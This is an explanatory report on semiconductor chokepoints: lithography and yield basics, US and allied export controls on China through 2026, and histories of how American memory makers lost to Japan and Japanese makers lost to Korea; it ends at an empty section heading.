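# How long semiconductor chokepoints last and how past dominance was lost

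## What is a semiconductor chokepoint, and when does it count as lost?

A semiconductor chokepoint is a product or step that is essential to chipmaking and controlled by so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can deny it to others. The best-known example today is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all of these machines, and the Dutch government does not allow it to sell any to China.

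American firms once led in both memory chips and lithography machines. Japanese firms took both markets from them, then lost memory to Korean firms and lithography to ASML. Those challengers could buy most of the tools they wanted, but China cannot, and its government is spending heavily to do without them. It is therefore harder to say how long a supplier's lead can keep a technology from a determined state than how long market leaders usually last, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as losing the lead.

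### From wafer to chip

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Machines lay a thin film of material on it, coat the film with a light-sensitive resist, and shine light through a patterned plate called a mask. A chemical developer then washes away part of the resist, and etching tools cut the film through the gaps. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times to build up transistors, which are tiny switches, and the wiring that joins them. It then tests the chips, cuts the wafer apart and sends the working ones for packaging. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts more than 1,000 steps across many countries in the full supply chain, which includes design software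 and purified chemicals.

Some chips on every wafer fail, and the share that work is the yield. A common approximation is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a chip of one square centimetre yields about 82%, and a chip of six square centimetres about 30%. Processors for artificial intelligence are among the largest chips, so an immature process hurts them most. Designers recover some of the loss by building in spare circuits.

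Engineers call each generation of chip manufacturing a node and name it in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. The number once corresponded to the size of a feature on the chip. It no longer does, but smaller numbers still mean more transistors in the same area.

Chips fall broadly into memory and logic. DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor accessed through a transistor, and each chip contains billions of these cells. Manufacturers build DRAM to common standards, so customers can usually replace one firm's part with another's, and makers compete on price, yield and capacity. Logic chips perform calculations. Their designs differ from customer to customer, and many designers don't own a chip factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC. Moving a design to another foundry takes months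 or years of rework, and the other foundry may not be able to make it.

### The generations of lithography

Lithography sets the limit on how fine a pattern can be. The standard estimate of the smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, is a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can take in. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. To print finer lines, a toolmaker shortens the wavelength or widens the aperture, and the fab lowers k₁ towards 0.25.

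In the 1960s fabs used contact printing, which pressed the mask against the wafer. This gave a sharp image but damaged the mask and left dirt on the resist. Projection printing, which reached the market in 1973, used mirrors to project a full-size image of the mask onto the wafer without touching it. The stepper followed in 1978. It projects a reduced image through a lens onto one small field of the wafer, moves the wafer a step, and exposes the next field. The stepper was slower, but the reduction shrank flaws in the mask along with the pattern, and the machine could align each field separately. The scanner, which spread in the 1990s, sweeps the image across each field through a narrow slit, so the lens has to be near-perfect only over the slit.

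The light changed over the same decades, from mercury lamps at 436 and 365 nanometres to lasers at 248 and then 193 nanometres, in the deep ultraviolet (DUV). In the mid-2000s toolmakers put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the numerical aperture to as much as 1.35. China can buy nothing more advanced than older models of these immersion DUV machines. EUV entered volume production around 2019. It uses light of 13.5 nanometres, made by firing a laser at droplets of tin. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

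By the formula, the limit for one exposure is about 36 nanometres for immersion DUV and about 10 for a standard EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33. A fab without EUV can still print finer features by multipatterning, which splits one layer over several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so cost rises and yield falls.

### Market share and the power to deny

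Writers often measure chokepoints by market share. In *Rethinking Export Controls*, the political scientist Dallas criticizes this habit, starting from an older test called "foreign availability". Under that test, a control fails if the target can get the item, or an easy substitute, from somebody else. If a supplier has 90% of sales but its customers could switch to a rival within a year, cutting them off would hurt them for that year, and the supplier would probably not win them back. A firm with tiny revenues can stop a production line if nobody else could make its part within ten years.

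Existing stocks of equipment also matter, because a ban on new sales leaves installed machines running. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, published by Hindustan Times in December 2026, cites an estimate that Chinese fabs already hold at least 340 DUV machines. Lawmakers in Washington have therefore turned their attention to the engineers who maintain them. The same article puts China's share of the world's 28 nm chips at about two-thirds. That share makes China dominant, but whether it is also a chokepoint depends on how fast fabs elsewhere could add capacity. Unlike Chinese fabs, they can buy any machine they like.

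Dallas warns of "mirage" chokepoints. He argues that high market share gives coercive power only if the supply chain is linear and the target cannot reach its goal without the final product. Otherwise the target may redesign the product or reach the same goal another way. For example, a buyer who cannot get the best processors might wire together many weaker ones. The warning applies strongly to design software and chips, but less to lithography, which is close to the simple case that Dallas concedes, a discrete machine that every advanced fab needs and very few firms sell.

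No single government holds most of these chokepoints. The United States and its allies together supplied everything on Khan's list of what China could not obtain elsewhere: advanced manufacturing equipment, materials, design software and licences to chip designs. The United States can block the sale of a Dutch machine to China only if the Dutch government agrees or if American law applies to the machine because of its American parts.

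### Five milestones

Any claim that a chokepoint has been lost needs to state which milestone it uses, because the possible milestones can be decades apart. A newspaper may report that China has "broken" a chokepoint when a laboratory shows a prototype, while a historian of the industry will more often date the loss from the year the old leader's sales collapsed. The table lists five milestones and applies them to one case, the AI processors that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produces for Huawei on imported DUV machines.

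| Milestone | What the follower can do | SMIC's AI processors for Huawei, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Make one example that performs the function | Reached |
| Working chips | Make chips that work in a real product | Reached |
| High-volume manufacturing | Process thousands of wafers reliably, at a commercial yield and speed | Doubtful |
| Own needs | Cover its own demand without the old supplier | Not reached |
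| World market | Take the old leader's customers in other countries | Not reached |

The doubt in the third row is about yield. Industry insiders put it at about 40% for this method, against a usual 80%, according to the Hindustan Times article. At those rates, SMIC must process two wafers to get as many good chips as a normal line gets from one, and the method also requires extra exposures. A state that wants the chips badly enough can accept yields that a company selling at world prices could hardly sustain, so for the state's purposes the milestone may already have been reached.

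The best evidence on the fourth row is what Chinese firms have tried to buy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports from licensing records that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. Some buyers may simply prefer Nvidia's products, so the figure is not an exact measure of a shortage, but it suggests that China does not make all the chips it needs.

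All these verdicts concern the making of advanced chips, which Huawei lost access to in 2020. For the lithography chokepoint, the same processors do not reach even the first milestone, because ASML built the machines that print them. They are evidence of how much China can make with foreign equipment.

The milestones don't always come in the same order. A state can meet its own needs with a product that nobody abroad would choose, and it then has little to fear from denial, even though the old leader's exports to other countries are intact. A leader can also lose the world market to a rival it never tried to deny anything. The period between a state's reaching high-volume manufacturing and meeting its own needs matters most for the leader's power to deny.

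The same care applies to measuring lag, the number of years between the leader reaching a milestone and a follower reaching the same one. In January 2021, Khan put China three generations and six years behind by comparing its production of "a small amount" of 14 nm chips with the 5 nm chips that were then the most advanced. Foreign fabs were already making both nodes in large volumes, so comparing when each side reached large-volume production would have given a longer lag.

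The MATCH Act, a 2026 U.S. bill on the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, sets its own test for whether equipment is still a chokepoint. Under the House committee's revised text, U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), equipment is a "key chokepoint" if no country of concern produces it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. Officials would review the list of chokepoints every year, so Chinese progress could in principle take a machine off it, but a core of already restricted equipment would stay on regardless of their findings.

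### The controls on China, 2019 to 2026

The Dutch government has kept EUV machines from China since 2019. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, which opposes the bill, a Chinese customer had ordered a machine that contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale itself. In that account, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead pressed the Dutch prime minister, and the export licence lapsed.

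The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to items that companies abroad make with American technology. In May 2020 the Commerce Department applied it to chips made to Huawei's designs. TSMC, which used American tools and manufactured Huawei's best processors, stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

Those measures targeted one machine and one company, but in October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed controls on China as a whole, covering advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It expanded the rules in October 2023. The equipment rules apply to fabs above a technical threshold. *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, from Tom's Hardware, summarises that threshold as logic below 16/14 nm, DRAM below 18 nm, and flash memory (which keeps data without power) of 128 layers or more. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls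 in 2023, when the Dutch restricted the best immersion DUV machines. In 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older immersion models from the US. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added more types of tools and about 140 companies to its controls.

The United States has since both tightened and loosened its export controls. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change that November during a trade truce with Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 processor, although Nvidia has since halted shipments. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved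 against Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in foreign data centres.

The MATCH Act would tighten the controls on equipment. Officials would first list the chokepoint equipment and the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, then press allied governments to adopt matching controls. If an ally missed the deadline for doing so, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that ally's exports, covering any item with any controlled American content. Fabs that foreign companies already own and run in China would be exempt from the countrywide ban, and the law would expire after five years.

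The versions of the bill differ in strictness. The bill as introduced in April 2026, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), set a deadline of 150 days, covered every immersion DUV machine, and required officials to refuse licences for servicing at the listed fabs. The House committee's text allows 240 days. The version that senators proposed for the annual defence bill kept the 150-day deadline and still covered every immersion machine, according to amuse on X. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that the sponsors had given up an outright ban on servicing and would instead require toolmakers to get American permission to maintain restricted machines.

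By then the MATCH Act was close to passing but was not law. Eastland's sources said that the last congressional leader whose consent it needed had agreed to add it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Dutch government and the European Commission want the Act scrapped. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

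## How did American firms lose the memory-chip market to Japan?

American firms dominated the market for DRAM in 1978, but most had left it by 1986. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, reports that their share of world DRAM sales fell from 70% to 20%. No export controls slowed their Japanese challengers. Japan was an ally, and its chipmakers freely bought American manufacturing equipment. In 1985 an official of the toolmakers' trade association said that many American equipment firms would have gone out of business without Japanese orders. The US government pressed Japan on prices and market access instead of restricting technology, so the case gives a rough idea of how quickly a lead can disappear when nobody tries to keep the technology from challengers.

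### Shares by generation

Irwin's 70% and 20% shares cover DRAM of every capacity, while many accounts quote the share of a single generation, which can be much higher or lower. American firms introduced the first widely used DRAM, the 1K chip, in 1970, and a chip with four times the capacity followed about every three years. Irwin counts 15 American producers of the 4K chip of 1973 and 12 of the 16K chip of 1976.

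Japanese firms broke into the memory-chip market with the 16K generation. American chipmakers had held back investment after the recession of 1974–75, and when demand surged in 1977 they could not fill their orders. Even IBM, which normally made its own memory, had to buy on the open market. Irwin puts the Japanese share of the 16K market at 40% by 1979. *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (Flamm 1993) gives 40% as the share of only the American market held by three Japanese firms, Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC, which is the safer reading because it is narrower.

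For later generations of memory chips, Flamm calculated shares of world output from the records of Dataquest, a market-research firm, and assigned each producer to the country where it had its headquarters. Some pairs of shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Year | 64K chip: Japan / US | 256K chip: Japan / US | 1M chip: Japan / US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 73% / 28% | Not yet on sale | Not yet on sale |
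| 1984 | 58% / 38% | 92% / 9% | Barely in production |
| 1986 | 67% / 19% | 82% / 15% | 99% / 1% |

The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* dates Japan's lead in 64K DRAM to 1981. In Flamm's data, Japanese firms were ahead from the first small shipments in 1979, but they began volume production in 1981. The American share of 64K DRAM then recovered for three years before halving after 1984. For DRAM of all capacities, Irwin says Japan's share peaked at 75% by 1986, while the museum puts it at 80% in 1987.

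Market figures like these usually leave out "captive" producers, companies that make chips for their own products. IBM was one, and in the mid-1980s it made more semiconductors than any other company. The figures therefore overstate how much America's ability to make memory chips had declined. The firms that collapsed were the "merchants", whose business was selling chips to other companies.

### What the Japanese firms did better

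Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) project for four years from 1976. The ministry put in about $200 million, plus interest-free loans, and brought Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba into joint laboratories. The firms worked together on circuit design and manufacturing technology, including steppers, but each developed its own products. Nippon Telegraph and Telephone, the state-controlled telephone monopoly, had started a similar programme a year earlier.

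Flamm calls both Japanese programmes highly successful, while Irwin thinks the government's role was modest. In 1986 the US government spent ten times as much on semiconductor research as the Japanese government, though mostly for defence. Flamm and Irwin can both be right, because the Japanese programmes spent a small sum on the mass production of exactly the chips the firms were about to sell. But MITI's large subsidy had ended by 1980, before Japanese firms made their main gains in 64K and 256K chips, so it better explains how they caught up than how they pulled ahead.

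Quality helped Japanese firms win customers. At the start of the 1980s, the computer maker Hewlett-Packard told an industry conference that it had found far fewer defects in 16K chips from Japanese suppliers than in those from American ones. American producers heatedly denied it but later conceded that the gap was real. By then, buyers were moving long-term contracts to Japan. Hewlett-Packard had tested delivered chips, so its comparison is at best indirect evidence of higher Japanese yields. A firm with a poor yield can still ship good chips if it tests them hard and throws the bad ones away, though tight process control tends to improve both yield and the quality of delivered chips.

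The evidence on capital is firmer. Between 1978 and 1985, Japanese chipmakers spent about 28% of their sales on plant and equipment, while American ones spent 16%. The American industry blamed the high cost of borrowing at home, and a strong dollar also hurt its exports. Irwin thinks the structure of Japanese business was perhaps Japan's most decisive advantage. The big Japanese producers were diversified electronics companies, often with a bank that held their shares and sat on their boards, which American law forbade. He cites research finding that Japanese firms with such ties produced and invested more during financial distress than those without them. American merchant chipmakers were mostly mid-sized companies with little besides chips to fall back on.

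The effect of Japan's protected home market is harder to judge. Until the mid-1970s, Japan restricted chip imports by quota and banned nearly all foreign investment in the industry. Texas Instruments was the exception, because it held patents that Japanese exporters needed and refused to license them until the Japanese government let it invest. In a 1976 survey that Flamm reproduces, a microprocessor with its supporting chips cost $95 in the United States and $150 in Japan. Robert Noyce, the chairman of Intel, argued in 1978 that high prices at home let Japanese firms sell abroad for little more than the extra cost of making each chip.

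His argument soon weakened. Around 1980 prices in the two countries were close to equal, so home profits could no longer pay for losses on exports. American firms still complained that Japan's market was closed, and in 1984 they had 55% of the European chip market but only 11% of the Japanese one. Sceptics in the Reagan administration replied that Japan's biggest chip buyers were also its biggest chipmakers and naturally bought from themselves, as IBM did. Protection probably mattered most before 1980, when it kept Japanese firms in business until they could compete.

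### The slump of 1985

American firms cut investment in each recession, while Japanese firms did not. One recession helped Japanese firms enter the 16K memory-chip market, and the next, in 1981–82, helped them take the 64K market. In fiscal 1984 they more than doubled their spending on chip factories, just before demand fell. In May 1985 American negotiators reportedly asked MITI to persuade Japanese firms to limit this spending, and MITI refused.

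American shipments of microcomputers fell by 8% that year after growing fivefold since 1981, and the DRAM market shrank by about 60%. The price of a 64K chip dropped from about $3 in early 1984 to $0.75 in mid-1985, and a 256K chip went from $31 to $3. American merchant firms went from a pre-tax profit of 14% of sales to a loss of almost 10%, and they were using less than half their capacity.

Intel helped create the DRAM business, but by October 1985 it had announced that it would close DRAM facilities and stop making DRAM. National Semiconductor did the same, and Motorola and AMD gave up DRAM to concentrate on other chips. Mostek went bankrupt. Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho, were the only American firms still selling DRAM to others, while IBM and AT&T continued to make memory for their own use.

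Japanese imports did not surge that year. A US government study that Irwin cites attributed three-quarters of the American industry's fall in revenue to weak demand and a quarter to lost market share. Japanese firms also made losses and laid off workers. Prices collapsed for both countries' producers, but the Japanese could afford to stay in the market until the collapse ended.

### Why a firm may sell below cost

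American producers accused the Japanese of selling chips for less than they cost to make. In this industry that can be sensible even for a firm with no designs on its rivals, because each batch teaches the fab how to raise its yield. The learning curve describes the effect:

C(Q) = C₁ × Q^(−b)

C(Q) is the unit cost once the firm has made Q chips in total, C₁ is the cost of the first chip, and b sets how fast unit cost falls. Flamm reports an industry rule of thumb that unit cost drops by 28% with every doubling of cumulative output. That makes b about 0.47, since 2^(−0.47) is roughly 0.72.

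Suppose a firm has made its first million chips and has a unit cost of $10, while the market price is $8. If it sells 3 million more chips this year at a cost of $10 each, it loses $6 million, but its total output quadruples to 4 million and its unit cost falls to 10 × 4^(−0.47), or about $5.20. If the price falls to $6 next year and the firm sells 8 million chips, it earns about $6.4 million, which more than covers the loss even if no rival goes out of business. A firm that refused to sell below $10 would have sold nothing in the first year and started the second with the same high cost.

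Economists call this forward pricing. In the simplest models, a firm sets its output according to the cost it expects at the end of the product's life, which implies a constant price throughout. Real DRAM prices fall steeply at first and then level off. Flamm comes closer to this pattern by adding a capacity limit, which firms must choose before mass production begins. They run their fabs at full capacity while yields rise, and sell at whatever price is needed to sell all their output. Early in the cycle, that price is below average cost and even below the cost of making one more chip, although no firm in the model is trying to drive its rivals out of business.

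Forward pricing, or selling below current cost in the expectation that costs will fall with experience, could explain the low price of the 256K chip, which was new in 1985. It fits the 64K chip less well, because the 256K was already replacing it and further experience would have done little to lower its costs. A simpler explanation for the 64K's price is that once a company has built a fab, each additional chip costs very little to make, and any price above that cost brings in some cash. Firms therefore kept production high in a slump and let the price fall, as American firms had done in 1974–75, before there was much Japanese competition.

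### The dumping cases

Under American trade law, a foreign firm is dumping if it sells in the United States below "fair value". When the firm's home-market prices do not cover its costs, the Commerce Department can calculate fair value from estimated costs plus a profit of at least 8%. A firm can therefore be dumping even if it makes a profit on its American sales.

Micron, which made only DRAM, brought the first case in June 1985, against Japanese 64K chips. According to Flamm, Micron itself had set off the slide in 64K prices with a sharp price cut the previous October. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed a case in September over EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power. In December the Commerce Department opened its own case on DRAM of 256K and above, without a company complaint. Separately, the industry's lobby, the Semiconductor Industry Association, had asked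 the government to act against barriers in the Japanese market.

The Commerce Department found that Japanese 64K chips sold for about 21% below fair value on average, and its preliminary figure for larger DRAM chips was about 40%. In May 1986 the International Trade Commission ruled by four votes to two that imports of the 64K chips had injured the American industry. The majority cited the producers' poor finances and the fall in prices.

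The two dissenters thought the industry was going through an ordinary downturn. One of them, Anne Brunsdale, noted that Japan's share of American DRAM consumption had fallen from 29% in 1983 to 13.5% in 1985. She also noted that Japanese and American producers together had made a gross profit of $165 million on the 64K chip over those three years, despite heavy losses in 1985. The Commerce Department's own report also weakens its case. Only one Japanese firm supplied profit figures that officials could verify, and it had earned more than 8% on 64K chips in the first half of 1985. The department assumed the same profit for the other firms when it calculated fair value, which raised the price they had to meet. In a comment printed with Irwin's chapter, the economist Andrew Dick finds little evidence that Japanese firms sold below cost.

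Selling below cost is predation only if the seller means to drive out rivals and recover its losses by charging more later. Noyce had warned of this in 1979, when he compared cheap Japanese memory to Middle Eastern oil before the West came to depend on it. His warning seemed to come true in March 1982, when the American price of 64K chips suddenly doubled and Japanese suppliers began to ration their customers. Flamm attributes the change to politics. After American firms complained about low prices, MITI told exporters to show restraint, and they cut shipments. The Justice Department then investigated the exporters for keeping prices too high, and a spokesman for one Japanese company asked whether the charge was dumping or running a cartel.

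Irwin concludes that high output and weak demand can cause price falls of this kind without predatory intent. Flamm also rejects the industry's claim that Japanese firms cut output together in 1985 because their American rivals had left the market. Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba announced export cuts that July, after pressure from Japanese politicians who feared American retaliation, and most of the American firms left afterwards. But Flamm takes the danger of a later cartel more seriously than Irwin does, and his best evidence for it comes from the years after the two governments settled the dispute.

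### The 1986 agreement

In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed the Semiconductor Trade Agreement. The Commerce Department suspended the cases on EPROMs and newer DRAM, and in return each Japanese exporter accepted a minimum price for the American market. Officials reset each firm's minimum every quarter based on its costs. MITI agreed to monitor prices in other countries so that American firms would not face cheap Japanese chips there. In a secret letter, the Japanese government also "recognized" the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years.

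By late September the American price of a 256K chip had almost doubled. Chips stayed cheap in Asia, and traders reportedly flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them into the United States, since a car boot could hold about 25,000. Washington accused Japan of failing to stop the cheap sales and of buying too few foreign chips. In April 1987 President Reagan put tariffs of 100% on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. MITI had already told producers to cut output, and firms now obeyed it more readily. The ministry also gave them guidance on how much new capacity to build, reportedly into 1988.

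When demand for computers recovered, memory chips ran short, and spot prices in the United States roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988. The official price floors can't directly explain prices that high, because American contract prices were well above them from late 1987 to late 1989. Flamm considers three explanations, which may all be partly true: producers misjudged demand and their own yields, MITI's guidance had held back investment, and Japanese firms were colluding.

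The case for collusion is stronger from 1989, when demand weakened and MITI had formally ended its production controls. Japanese firms cut output and kept prices above the floors while some of their capacity stood idle. One executive told Flamm that he would not lower his price because a neighbouring rival would follow. Another source described private meetings at which managers from the major producers had printouts of one another's output and capacity. This testimony comes from a few people, and Flamm had no reliable data on profit margins to test it against. Still, it shows how Japan's dominance could turn into something like a chokepoint. American computer makers complained that they could not get enough memory, and some suspected retribution. Irwin thinks Japanese suppliers were more likely serving their oldest customers first.

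An agreement meant to restrain Japanese producers had made them richer. They made an estimated $1.2 billion on the 1M chip alone in 1988. Higher prices also helped Korean firms enter the market. The main American winners were Texas Instruments and Micron, the two merchant producers that had stayed in memory. Memory brought in as much as 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales rose sixfold in two years.

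None of the merchants that had left the DRAM market rebuilt a DRAM business of its own. Motorola instead arranged to buy unpackaged memory chips from Toshiba and assemble them in Malaysia. A new fab took a year to 18 months to build and up to another year to bring to full production, while a new generation of DRAM arrived about every three years. Developing the process for each generation cost about as much as the fab. A firm that reacted to the high prices of 1988 would have reached the market late and with little experience, against rivals whose experience had already lowered their costs. The agreement did not shorten that delay and could not guarantee that prices would stay high.

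Several chip and computer companies tried to share the risk in 1989 through a joint venture called U.S. Memories. Its backers had to commit to buying part of its output, which Apple and Sun Microsystems would not do, and the venture collapsed in January 1990. In 1991 the two governments renewed the agreement without the price floors, at the urging of American computer makers. Foreign firms reached 20.2% of the Japanese market at the end of 1992, but few of the chips they sold there could have been American DRAM.

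### Recovery in microprocessors

The firms that had left DRAM did better elsewhere. A microprocessor, the chip that runs a computer's programs, gets its value from its design, and customers can't simply swap it for another maker's part. From about 1985, personal computers with Intel processors and Microsoft software took a growing share of the market. Sales of microprocessors and similar chips grew by more than 20% a year between 1988 and 1992, while growth in memory slowed to about 7%. Irwin therefore thinks the firms were right not to return to DRAM.

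The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan credits much of the American recovery to industry bodies such as Sematech, a research consortium set up in 1987 that the Defense Department supported with $100 million a year for five years. Sematech may have improved American manufacturing, but its work on production methods does not explain why the recovery came in processors rather than memory. Irwin notes that the American merchants' share of world chip sales had stopped falling by the mid-1980s, before Sematech could have had any effect. In 1993, seven years after losing first place, the American industry again sold more chips than the Japanese. It never regained the share of the DRAM market it had held in 1978.

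## How did Japanese memory makers lose to Korea?

The South Korean conglomerates Samsung and Hyundai entered the DRAM business in 1983, while Japanese firms were still taking market share from American ones. By 1992 Samsung sold more DRAM than any other company. Japan had five large producers, so its industry as a whole stayed ahead of Korea's for longer. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) dates Korea's overtaking of Japan in memory chips to 1999. Korea made almost none of its own chipmaking tools and had few customers at home, but it could buy machines and sell chips almost anywhere.

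### What Korean firms could buy

Samsung entered the chip business in 1974, when it bought a small company called Korea Semiconductor. Korea Semiconductor's founders had been making chips for digital watches in Sunnyvale, California, according to SemiWiki, a chip-industry website. Their backer would pay for expansion only in Korea, so they shipped their production line to Puchon, near Seoul. In 1982 Samsung spent a month reviewing the business and decided to concentrate on DRAM, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Kim Kwang-ho to Kim Ki-nam*.

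*The Case Study on Joint R&D of 4M DRAM Technology in Korea* (Joo, 2019) lists the technology that Korean firms licensed from abroad. In 1983 Samsung acquired the technology for 64K and 256K DRAM from Micron, and for other memory chips from the Japanese firm Sharp. A year later Hyundai licensed a 64K chip from Texas Instruments and a 256K chip from Inmos. Samsung built its fab in six months, according to Asia Business Daily's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle*. By the end of 1984 Samsung, Hyundai and a third conglomerate, GoldStar (later LG), had invested about 454 billion won in chips, more than half a billion dollars at the time.

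Engineers also brought know-how to Korea. *FAB / Vol. II*, an unsigned online history, says Samsung set up a subsidiary in Silicon Valley in 1983 and links this to the return of Korean engineers from America. It also describes a training programme at KAIST, a state science institute, under a professor who had come home from the American chipmaker Fairchild in 1975. One of his students later led Samsung's work on the 16M chip. Japanese engineers also moonlighted in Korea.

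Korean firms depended on foreign machines far more than the Japanese had. Japanese chipmakers cut the imported share of their equipment from 70–80% in 1976 to about half in 1980. In 1989, when Korea was already a major DRAM producer, it still imported 97% of its equipment and 90% of its raw materials. It also exported about 90% of the chips it made, so foreign buyers had to trust a newcomer. Samsung's 256K chip passed IBM's quality tests.

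Once Samsung was mass-producing the 256K chip, foreign firms began to treat it as a rival and became reluctant to license newer designs. In January 1986 Texas Instruments sued Samsung and several Japanese companies over DRAM patents. The Japanese firms countersued over their own patents and settled through cross-licences in 1987. Samsung had no comparable patents to trade, and a court in California found that it had infringed.

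The Korean firms asked their government for help, and in October 1986 it began a joint project with them to develop the 4M chip. ETRI, the state electronics institute that ran the project, gave each firm its own targets instead of having them all work on one design. Samsung received more money because it was ahead, on condition that it shared its results with the others. The project produced a working chip in February 1988 and, a year later, a pre-production version with a target yield of 20%.

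By then Korean engineers no longer needed foreign chip designs, but they still depended on foreign machines. The project did only basic research on equipment and materials. If the United States and Japan had stopped selling chipmaking tools to Korea in 1986, Samsung and Hyundai would have had to find substitutes for nearly everything in their fabs. Korea's rise therefore indicates how fast a follower can take over a product when it can buy the tools to make it, but not how long it would have taken to replicate those tools. Losing foreign customers would also have hurt Korea much more than it would hurt China, which has a large home market.

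### How the gap closed, generation by generation

A follower that started work on each new DRAM chip only when the leader's version went on sale would always be late. Japanese firms avoided this delay in the late 1970s by developing the 16K and 64K chips at the same time, and Samsung did the same with the 4M and 16M. The method suits DRAM because engineers knew in advance the capacity of the next chip and roughly how small its features had to be.

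The table compares Samsung with the first company to put each chip into commercial production. The leaders' dates come from *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008).

| DRAM generation | First commercial production | Samsung's progress | Samsung's gap, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1980, Hitachi | On sale in 1984 | About 48 |
| 256K | 1983, Fujitsu | Developed in 1985 | About 24 |
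| 1M | 1986, Toshiba | Working chip in July 1986 | About 12 |
| 4M | 1989, Hitachi | In production in 1989 | About 6 |
| 16M | 1991, Hitachi | Mass production in 1991 | About 0 |
| 64M | 1994, NEC and Samsung | Commercial production in 1994 | About 0 |

The figures for the 256K, 1M and 4M chips come from *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009), a short blog post that cites no evidence and does not say exactly which milestones it compares. The other figures are differences between calendar years, so they could be off by up to a year. Sources also disagree about who was first. Shin says Samsung was the first to mass-produce the 16M chip, while Chuma and Hashimoto say Hitachi was the first to produce it commercially. For the 64M chip, their table of first production gives 1994 for both NEC and Samsung, but the dated chips they examined include one from Hitachi in 1993 and none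 from Samsung until 1995.

Korea trailed Japan by about two years in developing both the 1M and 4M chips. Japanese firms presented experimental 1M chips at the industry's main design conference in 1984 and 4M chips in 1986, while Korea had working versions in 1986 and 1988. Yet Samsung began making the 4M chip in the same year as Hitachi, so it must have done most of its catching up between the first working chip and mass production.

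Shin's account of the 16M chip fits this. Toshiba had a sample in 1989, slightly before Samsung, and Toshiba's was much faster. But Samsung took two years to go from development to mass production, and the established firms took three. Samsung designed and produced its chips at one site, and its production engineers took part in development from the start. When something went wrong, its teams investigated several likely causes at the same time. It also used pilot lines to estimate a new chip's yield before full production. Most of this evidence comes from Samsung's officials and records, though Chuma and Hashimoto, writing from the Japanese side, also find that Samsung was weaker in basic process technology but quicker to put it to use.

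### The price floors of 1986

Samsung's first 64K chips went on sale in 1984, shortly before the DRAM industry's worst slump up to that time. American firms with much more experience than Samsung had left the market by 1986, and a long period of low prices might have driven out the Korean entrants too.

The 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan stopped prices from falling, but its price floors and the output cuts that followed bound only Japanese firms, the Korean firms' strongest rivals. Korean firms could still expand and set prices freely. The price of a 256K chip, which would normally have kept falling, rose slightly over the next three years. Shin describes this as a respite in which the Korean newcomers could recover their early investment and keep competing.

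Chuma and Hashimoto think the agreement mattered even more. They calculate that the price per bit of DRAM fell by a factor of five between 1985 and 1995, and by a factor of 250 over the following decade. Samsung's and Micron's chip sales grew by about 40% a year from 1986 to 1995, against about 10% for the Japanese firms. Some of that difference arose because companies that start small grow faster. Market prices soon rose well above the official floors, so output cuts and strong demand probably helped Samsung more than the floors did.

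High prices helped the Japanese firms too. They earned an estimated $3–4 billion in extra profit from the agreement, according to Shin, so they could have afforded to match Korean investment in the years that followed.

### Investing in a downturn

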